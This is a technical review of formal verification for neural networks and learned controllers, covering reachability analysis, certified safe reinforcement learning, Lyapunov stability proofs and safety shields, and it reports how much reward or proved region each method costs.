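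Restricting the networks does little to make verification easier. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is still NP-complete for networks with one input and only four neurons per layer, though it is easy with one neuron per layer. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), Soltanalian proved that the problem can remain hard even after small random changes to every weight. For controllers, engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall as the system moves towards its target. *Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that checking this condition for a function computed by a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, and so as hard as proving that a classifier has no counterexample.

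Unstable ReLUs make verification slow. Each can be on or off, so 20 of them allow about a million combinations and 100 allow about 10³⁰. Branch and bound can usually rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially. The running time in practice depends on the network's weights. IBP training leaves very few unstable ReLUs, while adversarial training leaves many.

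NP-completeness does not by itself imply lower accuracy. It applies to a verifier that must handle any network, whereas the people training a network can choose one that is easy to verify. The approximation theorems show that there are accurate networks that are easy to verify. Lipschitz networks avoid the search for counterexamples. NP-completeness does make it unwise to train for accuracy alone and expect a complete verifier to finish afterwards.

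### Which limits matter in practice?

Prach and Lampert's Lipschitz network did very well on its training pictures but much worse on new ones. If Lipschitz networks were unable to represent robust classifiers, it would have failed on the training pictures too. Its main weakness was therefore generalisation, which more data or better training might improve.

For interval methods the answer is less clear, because none of the theorems gives the size of an interval-provable classifier for CIFAR-10. A seven-layer network like CNN7 may well be too small. But randomized smoothing certifies more pictures than interval methods at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, though only with high probability, and the Lipschitz network SortNet certifies more at 8/255. Both have similar or higher clean accuracy. So another kind of network can avoid at least part of the loss in interval training.

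A stronger verifier helps mainly at small radii, where it allowed SABR and MTL-IBP to constrain the network less during training. At 8/255, a complete verifier certified barely more images than the quick CROWN method, so better results at this radius will have to come from different training or a different architecture.

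## How much reward does a controller lose when its safety is proved?

In published tests, controllers with a safety proof have earned up to 44% less reward than controllers without one. The difference was small in several tasks, and the version with a proof earned more where the original controller often crashed. Most of these proofs cover simple systems, short periods or both.

### Following a set of states through time

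A test run follows the system from one starting state. Closed-loop reachability analysis follows it from all the allowed starting states at once. It begins with a set X(0) that contains them all and repeats two operations at every step:

1. bound the actions that the controller can choose for the states in the current set;
2. bound the states that the system can move to under those actions.

With g as the model of the system and π as the controller, each new set must satisfy

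X(t+1) ⊇ { g(x, π(x)) : x in X(t) }.

If none of the sets up to X(T) overlaps the unsafe set, the controller is safe for T steps. If X(t+1) lies inside X(t), the system can never leave X(t), so the proof covers all later steps too. Engineers call such a set forward invariant.

Slightly loose bounds can widen quickly from one step to the next. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane and the controller moves it by u = −x/2, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the distance halves at each step. If x starts in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−½, ½], and a verifier that bounds x and u separately gets [−1.5, 1.5] for the next position. After ten steps, its interval extends about 58 metres to either side of the centre, while the real car is within a millimetre of it.

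As with image classifiers, the looseness comes from ignoring a dependency. CROWN would be exact on this linear example, but neural controllers are nonlinear, so some error remains. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools for neural controllers often had large over-approximation errors.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, measured how much error remains with newer methods. For six linked quadrotors (drones with four rotors), their position bounds after 100 steps were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. When they followed a single quadrotor for five times as long as in their main tests, the bounds became infinite in 42% of cases, and in the rest the bounds' median volume was 18.6 times that of the sampled states.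 Splitting the starting set and bounding each piece separately lowered these figures to 24% and 6.2.

Loose bounds favour controllers that keep their distance from danger. If the bounds on a car's position are 0.3 metres too wide on each side, the verifier will reject a controller that passes 0.2 metres from an obstacle, even if the car would never hit the obstacle. A controller that takes a wider path can pass the check but arrives later. Slow movement and gentle reactions also tend to keep the bounds narrow. A less cautious controller can also get a proof by steering firmly back to a planned path, which brings nearby states together and so narrows the bounds.

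### Five driving and flying tasks

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained controllers to maximize reward while being provably safe for the first K steps of a 500-step run. In one task a car follows a lane, and in another it avoids five moving obstacles. In the other three, a quadrotor flies past five obstacles: fixed ones in two dimensions, moving ones in two dimensions, and fixed ones in three dimensions.

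They replaced each vehicle's equations of motion with a small two-layer ReLU network with 6 to 16 neurons per layer. K steps of driving or flying then form one deep network, whose outputs an ordinary verifier can bound. The proof applies only to that network and does not cover the real vehicle.

Training follows a curriculum with one phase for each step of the horizon. In phase k, the verifier splits the starting region into a grid and bounds where each part of it can be after k steps. The loss is

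L = L_RL + λ · L_bound,

where L_RL is an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss that rewards performance and penalises unsafe behaviour. L_bound grows with the overlap between the bounds and the unsafe set, and λ sets its weight. Parts of the grid that come close to danger go into a memory and stay in the loss, so that training for step 30 does not undo the safety of step 10.

To save computation, the verifier reuses its bounds from an earlier step as a new starting set. For lane following over 20 steps, this cut the time for 20 training rounds from 186 to 25 seconds.

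One controller often can't be proved safe from every starting state. Wu and colleagues therefore group the failing parts of the grid by the kind of violation, such as a possible collision with a particular obstacle, and fine-tune a copy of the controller for each group. The starting state determines which copy is used. In the 3D task, a single controller was proved safe from only 74.7% of the starting region, while the full set covered all of it. Lane following needed one controller, vehicle avoidance two, and the 2D quadrotor four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones.

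The five baselines, PPO-Lag, PPO-PID, CAP, MBPPO and RESPO, are trained to avoid unsafe states but not to make their safety provable. In the table, "steps proved" is the largest number of steps for which safety was proved from the entire starting region, and the baseline figure is the best of the five. Observed safety is the share of the starting region from which a controller ran for 500 steps without a violation, estimated from ten million samples. The last two columns compare Wu and colleagues' controllers with the baseline that earned the most reward.

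| Task | Steps proved: verified / baseline | Observed safety: verified / baseline | Reward: verified / baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane following | 80 / 8 | 100% / 99.9% | 214 / 383 (RESPO) |
| Vehicle avoidance | 50 / 13 | 100% / 89.5% | 401 / 393 (CAP) |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 / 14 | 100% / 97.5% | 401 / 411 (PPO-PID) |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 / 8 | 100% / 99.3% | 364 / 374 (MBPPO) |
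| 3D quadrotor | 15 / 4 | 100% / 88.3% | 122 / 145 (PPO-PID) |

Each reward is an average over only ten episodes. With fixed obstacles, the 2D quadrotor's 10-point loss is well within the standard deviation between episodes, which is 20 to 25 points. The 8-point lead in vehicle avoidance could also be chance. With moving obstacles, rewards varied much less, so the 10-point loss is probably real, but it is under 3% of the reward.

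On the 3D quadrotor, the verified controller earned 16% less reward than the baseline. That baseline broke a safety rule from nearly 12% of the starting region, so part of its higher reward may come from taking risks. On the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles, the safest baseline, which was 99.9% safe, earned 339, or 62 points less than the verified controllers.

The loss is clearest in lane following, where the verified controller earned 44% less reward than RESPO and about a third less than the lowest-scoring baseline, although all the baselines were at least 99.9% safe. The reward at each step is e^(−d), where d is the car's distance from a target state in which it is in the centre of the lane, pointing straight ahead and moving at a set speed. The verified controller's total of 214 over 500 steps averages 0.43 per step, which is what a car would earn if it stayed at d = 0.85. RESPO's total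 of 383 corresponds to d = 0.27. The safety rules allow the car to be at most 0.7 from the centre, so position alone cannot explain a steady distance of 0.85. The verified car probably drives too slowly, which would also keep the bounds on its position small.

The proof may not account for the whole loss. For this task, Wu and colleagues also penalized unsafe states heavily during training, which alone could have made the controller more cautious. The lane-following proof also covers the longest horizon of the five, and because they tested only one horizon per task, the effect of a shorter one on reward is unknown.

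The proofs cover only the start of each run. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the 3D proof covers 0.3 seconds of a 10-second flight and the 2D proofs cover one second. After that, the evidence for safety comes from sampling. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a much weaker guarantee than a forward invariant set. The small reward losses in the quadrotor tasks are therefore the losses from proving safety for a short period, and proving it for the whole flight might reduce reward more.

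### Repairing a controller only where its proof fails

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, start with a finished controller and change it only where the proof fails. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into rectangular cells and take the same action throughout each cell. The verifier therefore has to over-approximate only the vehicle's motion, not a neural network as well.

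Researchers have also distilled trained networks into simpler controllers that are easier to verify, such as the decision trees Bastani and colleagues extracted in 2018. Kresse and colleagues instead train the cell-based controller directly, in a form that converts exactly into a digital circuit.

Blocking the last action before a crash may not prevent it, because a car going too fast will crash even if it brakes. If the reachable set touches the unsafe set, ReachECO looks for a safe alternative at the step before. If there is none, it goes back another step and looks for a safe sequence of two actions, and so on. It can also learn a losing set, the states from which no available action prevents a crash, and treat those states as unsafe. Finally, a solver picks one action for each cell so that all the repairs work together, keeping the actions close to the original ones. Reachability analysis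 then resumes from the earliest step the changes affect. If the search fails, ReachECO returns "unknown".

The main test is adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit the one in front. The controller receives the distance between the cars and their relative speed. It earns up to 10 points per step, fewer if it brakes or accelerates hard, and loses 2,000 points for a crash. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers and ran each 1,000 times before and after repair.

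| Controller | Crashes before repair | Reward before | Reward after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.6% | 2,440 | 3,943 |
| 2 | 33.4% | 1,957 | 3,916 |
| 3 | 12.2% | 3,183 | 3,895 |
| 4 | 29.8% | 2,091 | 3,798 |
| 5 | 22.1% | 2,499 | 3,754 |

Mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, and no repaired controller crashed. The proofs have no time limit, because the reachable sets stop growing. The proofs cover about 96% of the states in which the cars are approaching each other, are less than 100 metres apart and can still avoid a crash.

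Almost all of the increase comes from avoided crashes. If controller 3 had earned 3,895 in every safe run before the repair and −2,000 in every crash, its average would have been 3,176, and the actual average was 3,183. The same calculation comes within 21 points of the actual average for each of the other four controllers. The original controllers must therefore have earned about as much in their safe runs as the repaired ones do, so the repair took away almost no reward where the controller already worked.

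This was possible because the repairs were local. They changed the action in 8.2% of states when ReachECO was given the exact losing set, as in the table, and in 12.6% when it was given only the rule that collisions are unsafe. Most of the changed states were close to the boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable. When Kresse and colleagues instead retrained the controllers on the failures the verifier found, the action changed in 97% of states.

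ReachECO also repaired controllers that dock a spacecraft under a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. The proofs cover the whole approach until docking, which takes more than 850 steps. The first of three controllers kept its reward of 3.07 after a repair to five cells, and the second needed no repair and earned 2.99. Before its repair, the third broke the speed limit in 24% of test runs from the starting region. The repair raised its reward from 3.00 to 3.06. An ordinary neural network without a proof earned 3.10, so the verified controllers earned 1 to 3% less. That difference includes any loss from using cells instead of an ordinary network.

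In another task, a simulated car had to drive around two obstacles. The original controller made no mistakes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The test runs almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the repair removed rare failures or only satisfied a verifier whose bounds were too loose.

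These systems have only two or four state variables, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The docking controllers divide each of four variables into 162 intervals, giving about 690 million cells. The same grid for the 12 variables of Wu and colleagues' 3D quadrotor would have about 3 × 10²⁶. ReachECO processes only the cells that the system may reach, but reachable sets also cover many more cells in higher dimensions. The cruise-control model also allows relative braking of 100 m/s², about ten times what an ordinary car can achieve. The results show that local repair can preserve reward in small systems, but they are weak evidence that it would do so for robots with many joints or cars that steer by camera.

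### Making a controller easier to prove without changing what it does

A controller can sometimes become much easier to verify without becoming more cautious. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) compares two controllers trained for a simple vehicle with three state variables. The training loss penalised the volume of the CROWN bounds, with a weight of 4 for one controller and 0.05 for the other. The controller with the larger weight had much tighter bounds, but the two vehicles moved almost identically in sampled runs. This comparison isolates the effect of verifiability on performance better than most, though it covers only one pair of controllers and the paper reports no rewards for them.

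Shen and Chou found something similar with a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. On 1,000 test cases, penalising the size of the reachable sets made them much tighter and only slightly reduced how accurately the networks predicted or followed the intended motion.

Training for tight bounds reduces an image classifier's accuracy much more than it reduces a controller's reward. One likely reason is that Chaudhury and colleagues' controller has three inputs, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the controller's bounds can become loose in far fewer ways. Also, a vehicle can often reach its goal by many nearly equivalent routes, so training can select one that is easy to verify.

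### When the sensors may be wrong

The loss can be larger when the guarantee must also cover sensor readings that an attacker or a fault may shift by up to ε at every step. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives a small example. The state starts at 1, and the controller's action equals the state it observes. The state plus the action gives both the step's reward and the next state. Without random noise, two steps with correct readings earn 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.5, the first action may be only 0.5, the next state 1.5 and the second action 1, so the guaranteed reward is 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.

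Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train controllers for this kind of guarantee in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They pass the whole set of possible readings through the controller and penalise the size of the resulting set of actions. The resulting controllers could be verified for perturbations up to nine times larger than ordinary controllers could. One navigation controller took 2 seconds to verify, while its ordinary counterpart took 423 seconds. Adversarial training helped against the attacks used in training but did not raise the guaranteed reward, which matches the results for image classifiers.

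The most robust version earned less than an ordinary controller when perturbations were small or absent. In a task where a quadrotor moves to a set height, it flew more slowly and arrived later. This loss seems to come mainly from robustness itself, since a controller that reacts strongly to its height reading will also react strongly to a false one. Wendl and colleagues recovered the guaranteed reward at small perturbations by moving part of the penalty from the range of actions to the range of rewards predicted for those actions.

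*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) finds that training a controller to be more averse to risk raises its guaranteed reward up to a point, then lowers it as the controller becomes too conservative.

Randomized smoothing of the observations can also greatly reduce performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applied it to controllers that guide several agents to their destinations. With noise of σ = 0.10, the success rate without any attack fell to about 65% for every training method tested. The paper therefore recommends using the controllers without smoothing, so the certificate does not apply to them.

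For more complex robots, the available guarantees are weaker. Wendl and colleagues could not verify a simulated one-legged hopping robot, because no existing tool could compute its reachable sets. Yang and colleagues certify rewards for that robot and three others by analysing a learned model of each robot's motion. Their certificates hold only with high probability, because the model may be wrong. Compared with two earlier robust methods, Yang and colleagues report much higher guaranteed rewards and similar rewards under attack.

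### When does a proof pay for itself?

The effect on reward depends partly on how often the original controller fails. In the cruise-control task, a crash lowers the reward by about 5,900 points, the 3,900 that a safe run would have earned plus a 2,000-point penalty. Controller 3 crashed in 12.2% of runs, so eliminating crashes added about 720 points per run. The repair could have reduced the reward in safe runs by up to 18% without lowering the overall average. If the controller had crashed in only 0.1% of runs, eliminating crashes would have added 6 points per run.

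Wu and colleagues' driving tasks are consistent with this. In vehicle avoidance, the baselines failed from 6–12% of the starting region, and the verified controllers earned slightly more reward than any baseline. In lane following, the baselines almost never failed, so a proof could add almost no reward and any extra caution reduced it. But the baselines for the 2D quadrotor with moving obstacles also failed from less than 1% of the starting region, and the verified controllers lost less than 3% of the reward. A safe baseline therefore doesn't have to mean a large loss, because the loss also depends on whether the controller can be proved safe without giving up something the reward measures, such as speed.

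The gains from repair also depend on a weak baseline. The reward rose because the verifier found failures that training had left in the cruise controller. A better-trained controller that never crashed would presumably have earned about as much as the repaired ones, even without a proof.

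## How much of a controller's working range can be proved stable?

Recent methods can prove that a neural controller will make a simple system, such as a pendulum, settle at its target from most of the starting states examined. For a drone model with six state variables, the proof covers only about 1% of the starting states examined, by volume. The loss from a stability proof is therefore usually measured by the share of starting states it leaves out, whereas safety proofs mainly reduce reward. In simulation, the system often settles at its target even from far outside the proved region.

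### From falling energy to a proved region

Most stability proofs use a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that must decrease along every trajectory until the system reaches the target. The physical energy of a hanging pendulum with friction behaves roughly this way. A pendulum that a controller balances upright has no such ready-made function, so researchers train V together with the controller.

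If the system follows ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, then V changes at the rate V̇ = ∇V(x) · f(x), which must be negative. For a controller that acts in steps, the usual condition is

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x(t)), with κ a small positive number.

A verifier has to check only one step from each state, so its errors don't accumulate over time as they do in reachability analysis.

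V must keep falling as the system moves, not just at the starting state, so the proof uses a level set, which contains all states with V below some value c. If V falls everywhere in a bounded level set except at the target, no trajectory can leave, because leaving would require V to rise. The whole level set then belongs to the region of attraction. The penalty is the part of the true region of attraction that lies outside the proved level set.

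### How computation enlarges the region

For the system ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x², the derivative V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴ is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. The state diverges if it starts at |x| > 1, so the true region of attraction is the interval −1 < x < 1.

An interval verifier divides this range into cells and bounds V̇ on each. On the cell [0.9, 0.95], −2x² lies between −1.805 and −1.620, and 2x⁴ lies between 1.312 and 1.629. Adding the upper ends gives +0.009, so the proof fails, although the true maximum is about −0.18. The bound is loose because the verifier bounds the two terms separately, as in the earlier examples. Splitting the cell at 0.925 gives upper bounds of −0.156 and −0.082, so both halves pass.

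For positive x, a cell [a, b] passes whenever a is greater than b². Nine cells of suitable widths can therefore cover the range from 0.01 to 0.99, and 13 can reach 0.999. With cells of equal width, reaching 0.99 takes about 100, because every cell must be as narrow as the last one. The difference matters much more in higher dimensions.

No cell that touches 0 passes, because V̇ is zero at 0 and the bounds are slightly too high. Some researchers leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so they prove only that the system gets close to it. Others analyse the neighbourhood separately. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) approximates the system near the target by a linear one and bounds the error, but it estimates part of that bound from samples, so this step is not fully proved. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for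 Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) uses explicit bounds to derive a radius within which V must fall.

### Checking only the states that matter

Earlier methods required the Lyapunov function V to fall throughout a box of states, then took the largest level set of V that fitted inside the box. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) shows how much of the stable region this can miss. In its example, the state is a point in a square and moves a tenth of the way to the centre at each step. Every point in the square settles at the centre, but if V is the squared distance from the centre, the older method proves stability only within the largest circle that fits in the square, which covers 79% of its area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill 8% of the cube.

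Yang and colleagues instead require that, at every state in the box, either V is at least c, which puts the state outside the region to be proved, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. The proved region can then extend to the edges of the box, and V may rise at states outside the region. This made the proof possible for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Under the older condition, attacks always found states in the box where V did not fall.

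Yang and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov function V on violations found by a quick gradient-based attack. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-type bounds with branch and bound, then checks the trained networks. The controllers have only two to four layers of eight neurons, but the largest proof still took 8.9 hours.

### Training on boxes instead of points

As with image classifiers, training on attacks does little to tighten the verifier's bounds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) introduce a certified training method, CT-BaB, in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. It divides the box of states into smaller boxes, computes an upper bound on the violation in each, and trains to lower those bounds. After each pass, it halves the boxes that still fail along the axis that reduces the loss most. A separate loss term keeps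 the proved region large, because otherwise training could meet the conditions by shrinking it to almost nothing.

For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. At the end of training, 95.6% of them passed without further splitting, and α,β-CROWN proved the rest. Starting the verifier from the boxes used in training cut its time from 144 to 49 seconds.

Region sizes in the table are volumes in the units of each system's state variables, so they can be compared only within a row. The shares are calculated from the published box sizes. In the two systems with limited sensors, half the state variables are errors in the controller's estimate of the true state. The earlier cart-pole result comes from a 2023 method by Wu, Clark and colleagues, and the other earlier results come from Yang and colleagues.

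| System | State variables | Earlier region | CT-BaB region | CT-BaB's share of the box | Verification time, earlier / CT-BaB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 505 | 88% | 33 s / 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering range | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% | 39 s / 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 6.26 | 12.2 | 52% | 94 s / 5.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.037 | 1.35 | 8% | 2.2 min / 2.7 s |
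| Planar vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 47.0 | 0.9% | – / 16 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.0% | 1.1 h / 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 8.9 h / 0.8 h |

The aircraft has no earlier result because the 2023 code skipped parts of the box, and training no longer succeeded once its developers fixed the fault. CT-BaB trains more slowly than Yang and colleagues' method, taking 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes for the quadrotor without lidar. Its total time, including training, was also longer on that system, but for the quadrotor with lidar it was 2.8 hours instead of 9.0.

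Comparing regions by volume exaggerates both gains and losses in higher dimensions. CT-BaB's quadrotor region has about 16 times the volume of the earlier one, equivalent to being 1.6 times as wide in each of six directions. A region 46% as wide as its box in all six directions fills only 1% of the box.

The proved share of the box also differs from the proved share of the true region of attraction. Nobody has measured that region for these controllers, but simulations give some idea of its size. Yang and colleagues report that their quadrotor with lidar reached the right height from most of the states in the box, but their proof covers less than 0.001% of the box. If "most" means at least half, the proof misses more than 99.99% of the starting states that work, and the proved region would be about a quarter as wide as the working region in each of the eight directions. Simulations can miss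 failures, but a few missed failures could hardly explain a gap this large.

### Letting the box grow

CT-BaB's pendulum region already fills 88% of its box, so a better proof inside the same box could add little. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the box during training. Its method regularly simulates the system from states inside the current region and extends the box to include the farthest states that the successful runs visit.

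Their V is based on a theorem by Zubov, which describes the true region of attraction exactly. One suitable function is

W(x) = tanh(a · ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt), with the integral taken over the whole future trajectory from x, and a and p positive constants.

The integral is finite if the system settles quickly enough and infinite if it never settles. W is therefore below 1 inside the region and equal to 1 outside. For ẋ = −x + x³ with a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W = x²/(2 − x²), which reaches 1 at |x| = 1. For harder systems, a network learns to approximate W. Training uses states from both sides of the estimated boundary so that the region neither collapses nor stops growing. A second stage removes violations that attacks find.

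Li and colleagues retrained the earlier methods for comparison. The table gives average region sizes over the successful runs among five.

| System | State variables | Best earlier region | New region | Evidence for the new region | Verification time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof | 3.6 s |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering range | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | proof | 3.8 s |
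| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof | 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | attacks found no violation | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | – | 1.2 billion | simulations only | – |

The new pendulum region is five times as large as the entire box used by the earlier methods, so much of the improvement comes from considering a wider range of states. The proofs exclude a small set around the target, less than 0.1% of the region, but show that the system enters that set and stays there.

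Li and colleagues report their largest gain, a factor of 150,000, for the planar quadrotor, but that figure does not compare regions proved stable. For that system they proved only that trajectories cannot leave one particular level set. The proof took 58 hours and does not show that the quadrotor settles. Verification is difficult partly because they treat motion as continuous, so the verifier must bound products of V's slopes and the system's velocities. The earlier methods use discrete steps and avoid those products.

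The comparison also depends on how well the earlier methods were trained. For the pendulum with a strong motor, Yang and colleagues' method averaged an area of 71 in Li and colleagues' runs, while Shi and colleagues list 239 for the same method. CT-BaB succeeded in only one of five cart-pole runs.

### Does a more flexible Lyapunov function help?

The level sets of a quadratic V are always ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions, while a neural V can follow a more complicated boundary. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos compared the two on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard system with two state variables and, in their version, no controller. In their plots, the region proved with a neural V is larger than those proved with two quadratic functions and is close to the true region.

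With a controller, the result depends on the system. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained the same kind of neural controller with six kinds of Lyapunov function V. Their best neural design, PLNet, keeps V between two multiples of the squared distance from the target. This guarantees that V is positive away from the target, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases.

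On the pendulum, PLNet's proved region averaged 821, compared with 324 for a quadratic V. On the path-following vehicle, the quadratic V had the larger region, at 56 compared with 24. Training and verification were faster with the quadratic V on both systems. Giving PLNet less freedom often helped. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli moved the two limits on V closer together, the pendulum region grew from 232 to 1,511, though they ran each setting only once. Their method still requires V to decrease throughout a square before they choose a level set, which favours functions with rounder level sets.

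### Larger than the classical region, or smaller?

The usual classical baseline is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). It approximates the system as linear near the target and chooses the linear feedback that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. The same calculation gives a quadratic Lyapunov function V. Far from the target, the approximation gets worse and the motors may reach their limits, so the region where LQR can be proved stable can be small.

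Yang and colleagues compared their neural controller for a planar quadrotor with an LQR controller whose output they capped at the motor limits, and verified a stable region for each. They plot the regions without giving volumes, but Shi and colleagues state that the neural controller outperforms LQR. The neural controller can therefore be proved stable from more starting states than this baseline. An earlier paper, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), found in 10,000 simulations that its neural controller stabilised a planar quadrotor from more states than LQR. It attributes this partly to the LQR controller not taking the motor limits into account, as the neural controller did.

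On some systems, the classical controller is provably stable over a wider range. One of Li and colleagues' test systems is the double integrator, essentially a cart on a frictionless track pushed with limited force. They proved their controller stable over a region with an area of 303. Control theorists have long known that a simple linear controller, capped at the same force, brings this cart to rest at the target from every starting state.

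Sum-of-squares methods, another classical option, search for a polynomial V and prove that it falls by writing −V̇ as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. They work best when the system is polynomial, and Yang and colleagues note that these methods can't handle the lidar model. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) reports larger regions with neural functions than with sums of squares. The systems it tests have random disturbances and no trained controller, so the comparison may not carry over to neural controllers.

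### Settling speed and control effort

Yang, Shi, Li, Ledesma Martin and their colleagues compare region sizes and computing times, but none reports how fast the controllers settle or how much control effort they use. A larger proved region could therefore come with slower or more forceful control.

The condition on V guarantees a minimum speed of convergence, and requiring faster convergence can shrink the region that can be proved stable. In the example ẋ = −x + x³, requiring V to fall at a rate of at least κV limits the region to x² ≤ 1 − κ/2. With κ = 0.1 the proved region extends to 0.97, and with κ = 1 only to 0.71. A stronger controller might restore the lost part. Hu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in training, though they do not measure it. They say that requiring V to fall quickly leads to forceful control and can make training diverge, while a weak requirement allows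 sluggish control and makes verification harder.

Cutting the pendulum's maximum torque to an eighth of its original value shrank Li and colleagues' proved region by 60%. It shrank CT-BaB's by only 9%, probably because CT-BaB's box had already restricted the region with the stronger motor.

*Neural Exponential Stabilization of Control-affine Nonlinear Systems* (2024) gives the clearest comparison of behaviour. In simulations of a system with three state variables, its neural controller performed almost exactly like LQR when the system started near the target. When the system started 20 times as far away, the neural controller still stabilized it, while under LQR it diverged after about a second. This suggests that a controller can work over a wider range without responding worse near its target, although two simulated starts are little evidence.

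## When do shields make a controller too cautious, and when do they cost nothing?

A shield, which blocks any action it cannot prove safe, lowers the best achievable reward only if the best safe controller would take some of the blocked actions. In published tests, one overly strict shield left trained controllers barely better than random ones. Several other shields raised the reward, because the unshielded controllers crashed or learned more slowly. A shield leaves the controller unchanged, unlike the repairs by Kresse and colleagues.

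### Safe actions and provably safe actions

Formally, a shield is a map from each state to a set of allowed actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three sets of actions in each state:

provably safe actions ⊆ safe actions ⊆ all actions.

An action is safe if it keeps the system out of the unsafe set and leads to a state from which the system can stay safe. An action is provably safe if the shield's check confirms that it is safe. Because the check usually relies on over-approximation, it may reject safe actions but never accepts unsafe ones.

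Let J_all, J_safe and J_shield be the highest rewards a controller can earn with all actions, with the safe actions and with the provably safe actions. The reward lost to the shield then has two parts:

J_all − J_shield = (J_all − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_shield).

J_all − J_safe is the reward lost by requiring safety, which only unsafe shortcuts can earn. J_safe − J_shield is the loss from conservatism, and better models or proofs can reduce only this part. For example, a driver who approaches every red light at full speed, because it usually turns green in time, arrives sooner on average. A shield that prevents this reduces the reward without being conservative.

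Rewards measured in experiments also depend on how well training went. J_shield can never exceed J_all, but a shielded learner may collect more reward than an unshielded one, for instance because it spends less of its training time crashing.

### How shields decide what to allow

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. They wrote the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and combined it with a model of the system. The standard calculation starts with all the states that do not break the rule, then repeatedly removes any state where every available action might lead outside the remaining set, until no more states can be removed. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state. For that model, these are exactly the safe actions, but the calculation is practical only for small systems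 with discrete states.

In a random system, every action may carry some risk. A probabilistic shield therefore allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk thus covers the future as well as the next step, on the assumption that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

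Such a threshold applies to each action separately and does not limit the risk of a whole run. If ten actions in a row each carry an independent 5% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 40%.

For continuous systems, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The shield allows an action only if

ḣ ≥ −α · h,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If a robot can set its speed directly, h can be its distance from a wall, and its speed towards the wall may then be at most α times that distance. At 10 metres, α = 0.2 per second allows 2 m/s and α = 1 allows 10 m/s. Neither value lets the robot hit the wall, but the smaller one makes it much slower. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable h is hard to find,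 especially when obstacles move.

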